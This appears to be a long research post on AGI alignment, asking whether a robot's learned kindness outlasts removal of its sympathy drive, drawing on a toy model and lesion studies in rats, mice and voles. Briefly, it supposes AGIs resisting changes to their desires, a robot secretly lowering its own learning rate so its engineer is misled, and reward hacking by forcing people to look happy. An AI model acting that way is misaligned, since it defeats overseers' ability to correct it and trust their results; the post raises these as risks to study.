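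In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes how one drive could take over from another. He imagines someone who loves Disney princess films so much that the love becomes part of their self-image, and they take pride in knowing everything about the princesses. He traces this pride to Approval Reward. A robot might similarly learn to help out of sympathy, come to think of itself as helpful, and go on helping out of pride.

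An engineer can test for this by removing approval too, which nobody could have done with the sailor. If the helping then fades, approval was keeping it going. If the robot keeps helping for thousands of scenes while it is still learning and gets no reward of any kind for helping, then Allport was right about that robot and Byrnes's account of desires needs revising.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* made an argument a little like Allport's. He thinks much of the morality that matters for AI comes from culture and reasoning, and only indirectly from social instincts. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century felt the general compassion that utilitarians recommend, but some people now feel it viscerally because they have spent so long with the ideas. If he's right, a robot that had absorbed enough moral culture might stay kind without sympathy. Byrnes replied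 that people absorb culture, especially from those they look up to, because their innate drives make them want to. But a drive needed to absorb a principle might not be needed to keep it, so his reply doesn't settle whether the kindness would last.

Byrnes is unsure how much real-world reward kindness needs. In his 2026 notes, he imagines an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that pride can motivate people for a while, but that in the long run they need actual experiences of winning approval or getting caught. People's behavior does deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional reminders, perhaps an engineer could find the parameter responsible and adjust it in an AGI.

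In the toy robot, the learning rate is a parameter of this kind. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the kindness last ten times as long, but it would also make the robot ten times slower to give up a desire the engineer never wanted it to have.

### Freezing desires on purpose

An engineer might want kindness to outlast the drive because the drive could eventually teach the robot the wrong desires. Every update makes the robot's desires match the reward function more closely, including the function's mistakes. If the function measures happiness by people's expressions, a capable enough robot could learn that forcing people to look happy earns more reward than helping them. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*.

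One remedy is to let the robot keep learning about the world but stop updating its desires. Byrnes thinks stopping all such updates at a fixed time would be too crude, though pausing some of them in some situations might help. Too little updating, or *under-sculpting*, has its own dangers. The robot would keep whatever desires it had when the engineer froze them, and those could depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers it started with.

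Byrnes considers that a minor problem compared with what happens when the robot meets something new. "Helping" is a fuzzy concept, and its connotations can conflict in an unfamiliar situation. If a man asks the robot to help him hide his gambling debts from his wife, doing so would help him in one sense and harm them both in another. People in an odd situation can keep thinking about it and notice their feelings, which Byrnes attributes to their social drives. A robot with a frozen desire to help and no sympathy would have only its old concept of helping to guide it.

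The engineer should therefore test the robot in situations unlike any it met in training, because a test with only familiar favours would miss what the drive still contributed. After the drive is removed, the robot might return lost keys as reliably as before but behave much worse when someone asks it to cover up a debt.

Byrnes thinks human compassion already depends on a selective pause in learning. He suggests that the learned predictor behind our sympathy for absent people learns only when someone is physically present, and otherwise keeps working without learning. If it kept learning when we were alone, the sympathy would fade, because the brainstem's innate detectors for faces and voices don't respond then.

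If an engineer disabled only the innate detectors, the predictor would stop learning and keep its old settings. The robot could go on feeling sympathy for years, and the engineer might mistake this for kindness that had outlasted the drive.

A capable robot might also protect its own desires. An AGI could edit its own learning code or avoid experiences that would change its desires, as Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. He expects AGIs to resist such changes by default, just as someone campaigning against nuclear weapons would refuse a drug that made him content with the world, because he'd stop campaigning. Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires and call it getting wiser.

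If a robot wants to stay kind and finds out the engineer has removed its sympathy, it might secretly lower its own learning rate. Its kindness would last, but the engineer would learn little about how long such desires last when the robot doesn't interfere. She should check that the learning rates are still the ones she set.

### What rats do when a reward loses its value

*Outcome devaluation* is a standard way for animal researchers to test whether an action still depends on what it's for. In an influential version that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The researchers then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

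Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing produced a food they disliked, because pressing produced no food. They must have known which food the lever used to produce and taken their new dislike of it into account. Psychologists call such behaviour *goal-directed*.

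Rats can lose this flexibility with practice. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) cites a 1982 study by Adams in which heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever even after the researchers devalued the food. Psychologists call this a *habit*. Byrnes compares it to finding yourself walking to your candy shelf without thinking about candy.

A robot may likewise change from one kind of agent to the other as it gains experience. After a hundred favours, it might still think about how pleased the person will be, so it would stop helping as soon as it lost sympathy. After ten thousand, it might pick up dropped keys without thinking about anybody. An engineer who removed sympathy only from very experienced robots could wrongly conclude that the drive had never mattered much, so she should also remove it from copies saved earlier in training.

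Changing a rat's need is closer to drive ablation than making it dislike one food, which leaves its hunger intact, and rats don't always adjust to a changed need. Byrnes describes an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water would have quenched their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever. Apparently, rats have to learn from experience that sugar water quenches thirst.

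### The salt experiment

Rats can also change their behaviour at once. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that whenever a particular metal lever came out of the wall, water about three times as salty as the sea would then be squirted into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

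After the rats had received at least fifty squirts of salty water, the researchers injected them with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. The next day the lever came out without any salty water. The rats went straight up to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Every time they had tasted water that salty, they had found it disgusting. They showed no new interest in a lever that had never predicted anything, so the drugs hadn't simply made levers in general more attractive.

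The experiment depends on the need being new to the rats. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory animals almost never run short of salt, because their food contains plenty of it. Byrnes isn't completely convinced, because the rats might sometimes have been slightly short of salt, eaten something slightly salty and learned a general rule. But he thinks it's more likely that the rats' brains had an innate rule that salt is good when salt is low, and applied it as soon as the lever made them expect salt.

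Several days later, once the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the lever appealed to them much less, even though they hadn't tasted the extremely salty water again. This is the result most relevant to drive ablation, because it suggests that removing a drive can weaken a learned attraction without any new experience of the reward. The evidence is less clean than for the original switch, because the rats had been free to drink a weaker salt solution in the meantime and may have noticed that salt was becoming less enjoyable.

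Robinson and Berridge attribute the instant change to reward circuits that include the nucleus accumbens and its dopamine supply. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. This makes the mechanism less certain but doesn't call the rats' behavior into question.

Other animals may adjust more slowly. Muzio studied toads that had learned to work for access to water. When salt solution replaced the water, or vice versa, the toads changed their behaviour gradually, a sign that they depend on habit. An engineer who expects every brain-like agent to react like a salt-deficient rat could be badly wrong.

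### Setting out to help and then losing interest

Byrnes thinks the rats reacted differently to salt and sugar water partly because of timing. The salt water arrived the moment the lever went back into the wall, eight seconds after it had come out. To get the sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. In his theory, the steering part of the brain can immediately reassess an event that is about to happen. But it gets very little information about more distant events, so a plan with several steps depends more on the stored sense that it is a good idea.

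The best evidence comes from a 1992 experiment by Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. When he tested them when they were full, they kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap to where the food would be. Pressing still seemed like a good idea to them, but the food had lost its appeal by the time they were close to it. The smell of food at the flap might explain this. Byrnes says a 1995 follow-up confirmed that distance from the outcome matters, though he admits such experiments remain hard to interpret.

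Dickinson once had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he could see the stalls, and gagged when he put the watermelon in his mouth.

If a brain-like robot works this way, then after the engineer removes its sympathy, it might still see the woman crying on the steps, fetch the spare keys from the front desk and carry them most of the way back, but lose interest just before handing them over. The engineer should record every stage, because she would wrongly conclude that the helping had ended at once if she counted only completed favours, or that nothing had changed if she counted only how often the robot set off.

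After enough of these trips, the robot would probably stop setting off, because each disappointment would lower the stored value of the plan. Dickinson would presumably have skipped the walk to the stalls the following day for the same reason.

### Brain damage in infancy and adulthood

Nobody can switch off a social drive in some people before they learn to be kind and in others afterwards, but doctors have compared people who suffered damage to the front of the brain at different ages.

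*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (2020), a review of how brain injuries affect people's lives, describes two young adults whom Anderson and colleagues studied in 1999. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, one after a vehicle ran over her at 15 months old and the other after surgeons removed a tumour when he was three months old. They had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. But both stole, lied and threatened people, and neither showed guilt or much empathy. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they mostly thought about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

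The same researchers had seen more than 25 people who suffered similar damage as adults. Those patients made poor decisions and had serious trouble in social life, but they didn't usually steal or attack people. They could still explain social rules and solve social problems in a laboratory, which the two younger patients could not do.

The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* reports on a later study with a similar result. People with early damage to this region more often approved of breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss.

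One explanation is that the adults had years of normal learning to fall back on. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests this, but also that early damage might disrupt the development of other brain areas that normally work with the damaged one. In that case, the patients with early damage effectively had larger injuries, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what people retain after they've learned it. Early damage isn't always worse, either. Mice can survive losing certain feeding neurons as newborns, but they starve if they lose the same neurons as adults.

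This is weak evidence about drives in any case. The prefrontal cortex belongs to the learning part of the brain in Byrnes's theory, so the damage may have destroyed the ability to learn from rewards while leaving the drives intact. Similarly, if an engineer broke the robot's ability to update $V$ before it had ever helped anyone, the robot would never learn to help, however strong a sympathy drive she gave it.

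The adult patients are still a useful warning for testing a robot, because they could say what a considerate person would do but often failed to do it. If the engineer removed a robot's sympathy and then gave it written questions about right and wrong, it could score as well as before because it would still know the answers. She needs to test its behavior, for example by seeing whether it stops for the woman on the steps.

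### What the engineer should measure

To find out how a trained robot's helping depends on sympathy, the engineer can make four exact copies of it and switch off sympathy in two. In each pair, one copy keeps learning and the other doesn't. The copies with sympathy show how much the helping changes over time for unrelated reasons, such as the robot getting bored with the test building.

She should plot each robot's helping separately against the number of favours it has done since the removal. If helping is a greater burden for some robots than for others, each might stop abruptly after anywhere from five to 22 favours, but the average would decline smoothly and look like a gradual loss of interest.

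Then she should switch sympathy back on. The table gives the results she could expect if one thing alone kept the helping going.

| What keeps the helping going | Sympathy off, still learning | Sympathy off, learning frozen | Sympathy back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stored value that needs reward** | Fades | Continues | May need a prompt to return |
| **The current reward function** | Stops at once | Stops at once | Returns at once |
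| **Another drive that took over** | Continues | Continues | Little change |
| **Functional autonomy** | Continues | Continues | Little change |

The last two rows look the same until she removes the other drives.

The prompt matters because, without it, the learning robot in the toy example would not start helping again after its sympathy is restored. The robot updates $V$ only after a favour, so $V$ stays at 0.28 once it stops helping. Restoring sympathy makes helping worth 1 again, but the robot still values it at 0.28, which is less than the cost of 0.3, so it never does the favour that would correct $V$. The engineer might mistakenly conclude that the removal had done permanent damage.

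If she makes the robot help just once, $V$ rises to 0.35 and it starts helping on its own. After another eighteen favours, $V$ is above 0.9. Similarly, the thirsty rats pressed the lever for sugar water only if they had already drunk it when thirsty. A robot that sometimes tried things at random wouldn't need her to make it help, but it could take a long time to recover.

If the engineer can read $V$ from the robot's code, they should record it from the start. After three favours without sympathy, the robot would still have helped every time, but $V$ would already have fallen to 0.73.

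## What have lesions shown about social motives in animals and people?

Neuroscientists can silence or kill selected neurons in an animal and see which of its social behaviours change. They have done this with rats that avoid hurting each other, rats that free trapped companions and mice that look after pups. Working out what the lesion took away is hard, because an animal that stops helping may have lost the motive, stopped noticing that anything is wrong, lost the ability to help, or become too drowsy to try.

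### Rats and the shock lever

In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. After recording which lever each rat preferred, they made that lever also give a one-second electric shock to a second rat behind a perforated transparent wall. They then counted how often the first rat still pressed it over three days.

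Nine of 24 rats clearly turned away from the lever that shocked a neighbour, using it 25 to 80 percent less. A few rats sometimes pressed neither lever, and one skipped 32 of its 60 free choices. Among 14 rats whose levers never shocked anyone, only one changed its preference significantly. Another eight rats had neighbours that received as many shocks as the neighbours of the strongest switchers, but at times unrelated to the levers, and none of these eight changed its preference significantly. So a neighbour's pain wasn't enough to put a rat off a lever unless pressing the lever caused the pain.

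The rats would give up some food to spare a neighbour a shock, but not much. Seven rats could choose between two pellets with a shock to the neighbour and one pellet without, and as a group they shifted towards the single pellet. Eleven others were offered three pellets with the shock instead of two, and they didn't shift significantly.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues then tested the anterior cingulate cortex, a region with neurons that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it witnesses another rat's distress. They injected the region with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in 11 rats and with salt water in 12 others. The injections began before the researchers recorded the rats' lever preferences, so the experiment compares two groups rather than the same rats before and after the injections. Both groups started with similar preferences. Once the shocks began,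 the rats on muscimol shifted away from the shock lever significantly less than the rats given salt water.

The researchers calculated that the difference between the groups is about three times as likely if muscimol reduces switching as if it does nothing. This evidence is more modest than the claim in the paper's highlights that silencing the region "abolishes" the rats' aversion to harm.

Muscimol doesn't seem to have made the rats sluggish. They went to collect their food as quickly as the others and spent as much time near the dividing wall. To test whether they could still change their lever preference, the researchers turned off the shocks and had whichever lever a rat was using less deliver three pellets. The rats on muscimol switched about as readily as the others, but only six of them and seven from the other group took this test, too few to rule out a small loss of flexibility.

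It is harder to tell whether the rats lost a motive or a perception, though an earlier experiment helps a little. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) silenced the same region in six rats and compared them with eight given saline. The six froze less when they saw another rat being shocked, but froze just as much at a cue they had learned to fear. Silencing the region left their own fear working but weakened the path from another rat's pain to that fear. In the robot's reward circuit, this would be more like damaging $e$, the estimate of how someone else feels, than like setting the weight on sympathy to zero.

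However, in the lever experiment, the rats on muscimol froze about as much as the others, which is hard to explain if the drug works by sparing them distress. Researchers could test perception by trying to teach rats on muscimol that a neighbour's squeal means food is coming. If the rats learned this easily, they could still hear the squeal and tell it from other sounds, which would strengthen the case that they had lost a motive.

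The rats may not have been motivated by sympathy. Before the experiment, every rat in the main groups had received four shocks in the compartment where its neighbour would later sit. Another 14 rats that had never been shocked showed no significant shift away from the lever. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues accept that a selfish motive could be enough to explain the behaviour, since the neighbour's reaction may remind a rat of its own shocks and make it afraid for itself.

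The timing of the injections also limits the conclusion. Rats that switched levers mostly did so in the first session with shocks, when the drug was already working, so the experiment tests whether rats need the cingulate to *learn* to avoid the lever. To test whether they still need it afterwards, the researchers would have to let the rats learn first and inject them later. They would also have to limit practice before the shocks. When they gave 21 rats about 480 extra trials before introducing the shocks, the group did not reliably switch away from the shock lever, much as heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

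### Opening the door for a companion

*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether rats would act to help another rat, rather than only avoid harming it. Each free rat spent an hour a day for 12 days in an arena with its cagemate shut in a plastic tube. The tube's door was meant to open only from the outside, and rats usually need several days to learn how to open it. Before each session, the researchers injected some of the free rats with midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people. They tested other rats with five chocolate chips in the tube instead of a cagemate. The table gives the average number of days on which a rat opened the door.

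| Injection | Companion in the tube (16 rats per group) | Chocolate in the tube (8 rats per group) |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5.7 | not tested |
| **Salt water** | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| **Nadolol** | 4.3 | not tested |
| **Midazolam, low dose** | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| **Midazolam, high dose** | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose hardly ever freed their companions, yet they opened the same door for chocolate on five days out of 12, so they were awake enough to work the door and able to learn how. Rats on the low dose freed their companions about as often as undrugged rats did, but unlike the undrugged rats, they didn't get reliably faster over the 12 days.

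The chocolate test is harder to interpret than it looks because the rats injected with salt water opened the door for chocolate only twice on average, though they had eaten four or five chips at a time when the researchers first offered it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues suggest that midazolam makes food tastier, or that the stress of the injection kept the salt-water rats away from the middle of the arena. In either case, the drug made rats more willing to go and get chocolate, and a large enough increase could hide some drowsiness or trouble with learning. A better comparison would use a reward that rats on midazolam want exactly as much as other rats do.

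A more convincing sign that the drug affected motivation is what rats did after they had succeeded once. When a rat with no injection freed its companion, it did so again the next day 78 times out of 81. Rats on the high dose did so 4 times out of 14. They had shown that they could open the door, but opening it didn't seem to give them much reason to do it again. This is what one would expect if midazolam removed the reward for helping. (It might also have impaired their memory of the day before, though they did learn to open the door for chocolate.)

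The rats received midazolam from the first day, so most of those on the high dose never acquired the habit of helping. The equivalent for the robot is ablation before training. The experiment doesn't show whether a rat that already had the habit would stop helping if given the drug.

Midazolam is also imprecise, because it strengthens inhibition throughout the brain. In Byrnes's circuit it might lower $u$, the arousal that scales every social reaction. An engineer who turned $u$ down would weaken sympathy and approval together, and couldn't tell which had been responsible for the helping. The nadolol group rules out one simple version of the arousal explanation, in which a pounding heart gets the rat to open the door. Nadolol blocks some of the effects of adrenaline on the body but doesn't enter the brain, and rats given nadolol helped as often as rats given salt water.

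Other experiments suggest that the free rats weren't just seeking company. In earlier work, rats kept freeing companions even when the two couldn't meet afterwards. In another laboratory, rats opened a door for a companion in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also argue that a rat seeking company would have opened the door on midazolam too, as it did for chocolate. This argument is weaker because it assumes that midazolam doesn't affect the desire for company, and the researchers mention that drugs of this type can reduce the release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour.

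The researchers left 20 rats for 40 minutes with a trapped companion they couldn't free, and measured how much the stress hormone corticosterone rose in each rat. When the same rats later had the chance to open the door, those with the largest rises were the slowest to help. Differences in the hormone accounted for about half of the variation in speed. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that rats help best under moderate stress, and that midazolam leaves them with too little stress and extreme conditions with too much. This would fit Byrnes's view that sympathy also gives people a reason to look away, since a rat that can't bear its companion's distress may find it easier to stay in a corner. But corticosterone also rises with pleasant excitement, so it is a poor measure of how sorry a rat feels for its companion.

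A drug's reputation in people is little help in predicting its effect on rats. MDMA is known for making people feel close to each other, but *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour* reports that it made rats worse at helping a companion in a pool. The experiment used 67 pairs of rats and gave each helper a different companion to help each day, so that an existing friendship couldn't be the motive.

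### Mice and pups

The drugs in these experiments act on the cortex or on the whole brain. An experiment on the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects many innate drives to be, comes closest to switching one off. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, studied how mice treat pups. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. Females care for them whether or not they have mated, and males start to do so at about the time their own pups are born.

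Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that are active while a mouse cares for pups, and found many in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. A large share of these neurons produce a small protein called galanin. The researchers injected the area with a virus that causes only galanin-producing cells to make a poison, which killed about 60 percent of those cells on average.

Three weeks after mating, 2 of 14 males that had lost more than half of these neurons cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 males that had the same injection but whose cells couldn't make the poison. The injured males moved normally and fought other males as much as before, so they weren't generally weak or indifferent to other mice. But they were slower to mate and mated less, so the damage affected more than parenting.

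In other males, Wu and colleagues killed about 70 percent of a different type of neuron in the same area. These mice went on parenting, mating and fighting as usual. This is the animal version of the robot that loses its battery reward. A lesion of similar size in the same place doesn't stop a male from parenting, so the effect depends on which neurons are missing.

Females stopped looking after pups only when they had lost more than half of these galanin neurons. If the virus had worked less well, the researchers might have concluded that galanin neurons had no role in parenting.

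Females that had never mated showed the most striking change. Wu and colleagues compared 15 that had lost more than half of the neurons with 15 controls. The injured females spent less time with pups, and a significant number attacked them. No mother or father attacked pups after the same injury, even when it stopped them from caring for the pups. The researchers infer that mating shuts down aggression towards pups through a separate mechanism. Whether losing these neurons led to attacks therefore depended on what else was holding the animal's aggression back. An engineer who removes a robot's sympathy and finds that the robot stays harmless should ask whether it would still be harmless without its other restraints.

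The same paper has an example of a lost perception that looks like a gain in kindness. Mice detect many social scents with an organ in the nose called the vomeronasal organ. Wu and colleagues studied 11 unmated males with a genetic defect that disables it. These males attacked pups much less than 17 normal males did, and many looked after them. They seem to have had the machinery for parenting all along, and a scent normally kept them from using it.

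Wu and colleagues also switched the galanin neurons on. They used a virus to make the neurons sensitive to light, then shone light into an unmated male's brain whenever he touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, and often groomed the pup instead.

Activating these neurons with light was enough to stop most attacks and start some grooming in males that would normally have killed the pups, but it wasn't enough for full parenting. The light didn't get the males to build nests or carry pups home. It also made them run around more and fight other males less. In fathers, it increased grooming but reduced crouching over the pups to keep them warm.

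In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes guesses that the signal for having another person in mind, the $g$ of the robot's circuit, comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, close to these neurons. If that signal came from the galanin neurons, killing them should also have disrupted fights between males, because a male has to register a rival before attacking him. The fights continued, although enough neurons may have survived to support them. Byrnes suggests searching more directly, by starting from an innate detector, such as one for faces, tracing where it sends its output and studying those places one by one.

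### Reaching the pups and being kind to them

Even a few thousand neurons that share one chemical can have several functions. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that galanin neurons in this area form largely separate groups that send signals to different parts of the brain. One group connects to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in the movements of maternal care. Another connects to the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons and is part of the brain's reward system.

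Kohl and colleagues used light to silence each connection in ten unmated females. They measured how much the mice wanted to be with pups by putting a barrier in the cage and counting how often each mouse climbed over it.

| Silenced connection | Grooming pups | Climbing the barrier to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| **To the periaqueductal grey** | Less | No clear change |
| **To the ventral tegmental area** | No clear change | Less |

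This is a double dissociation. A mouse can want to reach pups but groom them little, or groom pups that are nearby but make little effort to get to them. The connection to the ventral tegmental area looks more like a drive than the other connection does, because it affects how hard a mouse will work and leads to a brain region involved in reward.

But an animal can be driven to reach pups without being driven to treat them well. When Kohl and colleagues stimulated this connection in unmated males, the males climbed the barrier more often and then attacked the pups. An experimenter who measured only the climbing would have wrongly concluded that parental motivation had increased. Similarly, a reward for interacting with people might make a robot rush over to the woman on the steps, but the engineer wouldn't know what it would do when it reached her.

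However, when the researchers recorded from the neurons that project to the ventral tegmental area, they found no significant change in activity during normal parenting. As the mice entered the nest, the neurons responded in only 4 of 12 animals, and only weakly. Kohl and colleagues suggest that this activity may reflect an expectation of meeting the pups. Artificial stimulation may drive these neurons much harder than ordinary life does, so the climbing may exaggerate their usual importance.

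### Why human patients say less about drives

Human patients can describe what they feel, which would be a great advantage if their injuries were in the regions that produce innate drives. But most of what brain damage has shown about human social behaviour concerns the cortex, as with the patients whose early prefrontal injuries left them with little guilt or empathy. Byrnes's theory places the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

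Unlike the virus used in mice, a stroke or a tumour also can't affect only one type of cell. The preoptic area helps control sexual behaviour and body temperature, and *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* describes a role for its galanin neurons in sleep. A parent who lost this whole region and then neglected a child might be feverish or exhausted, so we could learn little about parental love from the neglect.

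Damage to the cortex can still impair one of the abilities we call empathy while sparing another. Psychologists distinguish *emotional empathy*, which means feeling some of what another person feels, from *cognitive empathy*, which means working out what the other person thinks or feels. A skilled con artist may have a lot of cognitive empathy and very little emotional empathy. A double dissociation would need one group of patients who wince when someone is hurt but can't follow what other people are thinking, and another group, with damage elsewhere, who have the opposite problem.

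Even a perfect result of this kind wouldn't locate the drive behind emotional empathy. According to Byrnes, wincing at the thought of an injured friend requires the cortex, a learned predictor and an innate circuit, and damage to any of the three could stop it. The same problem applies to the rats with a silenced cingulate, which is also part of the cortex.

Byrnes's theory suggests a way to tell these cases apart, because the brainstem's innate detectors should react to a voice even if the cortex doesn't understand it. Researchers could measure a patient's pupils and heartbeat during a sudden cry of pain, and again during a quiet story about a friend's bad news. If only the cry produced a reaction, the injury probably left the innate part intact but cut it off from the patient's thoughts. If neither did, but the patient still reacted to a loud noise unrelated to people, the drive itself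 might be gone.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such measurements, because a patient who ticks "I am often touched by things that happen to others" may be remembering what he was like before his stroke.

### People as a natural experiment

If people differ largely in the strength of their innate drives, as Byrnes believes, researchers could study those with unusually weak sympathy or desire for approval without injuring anyone. Such studies would give weaker evidence than lesions do, because these people may also have had unusual upbringings.

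The rats at the shock levers show that a few seconds of being shocked can produce such differences, which might be mistaken for inborn temperament. The nine that turned away from the shock lever also took longer to go and eat after shocking their neighbour, and spent less time eating. How loudly the neighbour squeaked, or how much it froze, made no clear difference. But rats that had never been shocked themselves mostly didn't turn away.

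Byrnes has also conjectured that one form of sociopathy reflects low arousal, and researchers could test this. In his circuit, a low value of $u$ shrinks every social reward by the same proportion. Someone with this condition should therefore care unusually little about others' suffering or about being admired, and should get little pleasure from an enemy's misfortune. A person who feels no sympathy but craves admiration or enjoys cruelty would need a different explanation.

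Researchers could look for this pattern by measuring how much people's arousal rises when someone makes eye contact with them, and comparing that with how they treat others when they have something to lose. They would also need to measure reactions to things other than people, to find out whether arousal is low in general or only in response to people. Following children from infancy would help show whether the weak reaction comes before the callous behaviour or develops out of it.

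The most direct test would be to raise arousal in people who have too little and see whether they become more concerned about others. If they don't, low arousal may accompany sociopathy without causing it. If they do, researchers would still have to rule out greater alertness as the explanation, for instance by checking whether the same people also got better at a dull task that helps nobody. The evidence from rats is mixed. Midazolam, which calms them, stopped most of them from helping, but among undrugged rats, those with the smallest stress response opened the door soonest.

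## When does a lesion point to the wrong cause?

Prairie voles are small rodents that form mated pairs, which huddle together and usually reject strangers of the opposite sex. Voles gene-edited so that they never have the receptor for the hormone oxytocin still form these bonds. For decades, drug experiments had suggested that oxytocin causes bonding, because giving it to voles was enough to make them bond and blocking its receptor prevented bonding.

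Either method could mislead. The drugs may have disturbed something besides the receptor, or the voles may have developed another way to bond. An engineer who removes a drive from a robot can run into both problems, and into others that come more from how she interprets the result.

### Voles without the receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disables the receptor, and confirmed with a radioactive tracer that none had working receptors. Each vole lived with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days, then chose between this partner and a stranger. The voles without the receptor huddled with their partners about as much as normal voles did. They were also more aggressive towards strangers than towards their partners, though the difference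 wasn't significant for males from one line.

Mothers without the receptor did raise fewer pups, and the pups weighed less at weaning, probably because the mothers' milk didn't flow properly. So the mutation had removed a receptor that normally does something in these animals, which makes the normal bonding harder to dismiss as a failed experiment.

Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the earlier drugs may have acted on other receptors too, or that the voles compensated for the missing oxytocin receptor as they developed. Oxytocin may also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone, in which case bonding never depended on the oxytocin receptor alone. The researchers found no increase in either hormone, and no difference in the vasopressin receptor in the few animals they checked. These results rule out the most obvious forms of compensation but not subtler ones. The researchers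 propose breeding voles that lack both receptors, and removing the oxytocin receptor from chosen brain regions in adults.

Losing some oxytocin receptors can have a clearer effect than never having had any. *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* reports that lowering the receptor by up to 40 percent in any one of three brain regions was enough to stop female voles from preferring social contact. But the experiment measured sociability, and a vole could start avoiding company in general and still be loyal to its mate.

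The two methods may also have measured bonding at different stages. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* describes evidence that voles without the receptor are less likely to bond with an animal they have lived with for less than a week, but do so eventually. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the receptor speeds up bonding without being strictly necessary. If so, removing the receptor would have a large effect in early tests and little effect in later ones.

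Their own results fit this explanation only partly. Females without the receptor already preferred their partners after six hours, the earliest point at which normal females do, so there was no sign of a delay. After five days with their partners, all ten normal males preferred them, but only five of the nine males without the receptor did, and three strongly preferred the stranger. With so few animals, the exact proportions mean little, but an average over the nine would have suggested a mild loss of interest in partners, even though most of them had a strong preference one way or the other. Long and colleagues say it is still unknown whether these voles compensate for the missing receptor.

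### Hunger neurons in newborns and adults

The case for compensation is stronger in mice. AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus named after a protein they produce, become active when a mouse is short of food and drive it to eat. In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) made these neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, then injected the toxin to kill them. Adults soon ate much less and lost weight, but mice that lost the neurons as newborns grew up eating more or less normally. *Starvation after AgRP neuron ablation is independent of melanocortin signaling* (Wu, Howell and colleagues, 2008) reports that adults that lose these neurons starve within a week.

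Newborns have more opportunity to adapt because their feeding circuits are unfinished. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, some of the connections from these neurons form only about a week after birth. Mice that lose the neurons as newborns also develop differences unrelated to eating. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant* mentions that their reward circuits change and that they respond more strongly to cocaine as adults.

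The compensation is incomplete. Mice that lost the neurons as newborns seem normal when food is always available, but *The p75 neurotrophin receptor in AgRP neurons is necessary for homeostatic feeding* describes a harder test, in which food is available only during the day, when mice normally sleep. Ordinary mice learn to expect the meal and eat more of it. Mice without the neurons do neither, although they manage when the food comes at night.

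The result in adults isn't necessarily the correct one. Killing the neurons also suddenly releases other cells that they normally inhibit, and some of those cells suppress appetite. A mouse might therefore stop eating because its hunger is gone or because these cells are suppressing its appetite. Wu, Howell and their co-authors tested one such route, the melanocortin system, and report in their title that it isn't what starves the mice, but other cells could still be overactive.

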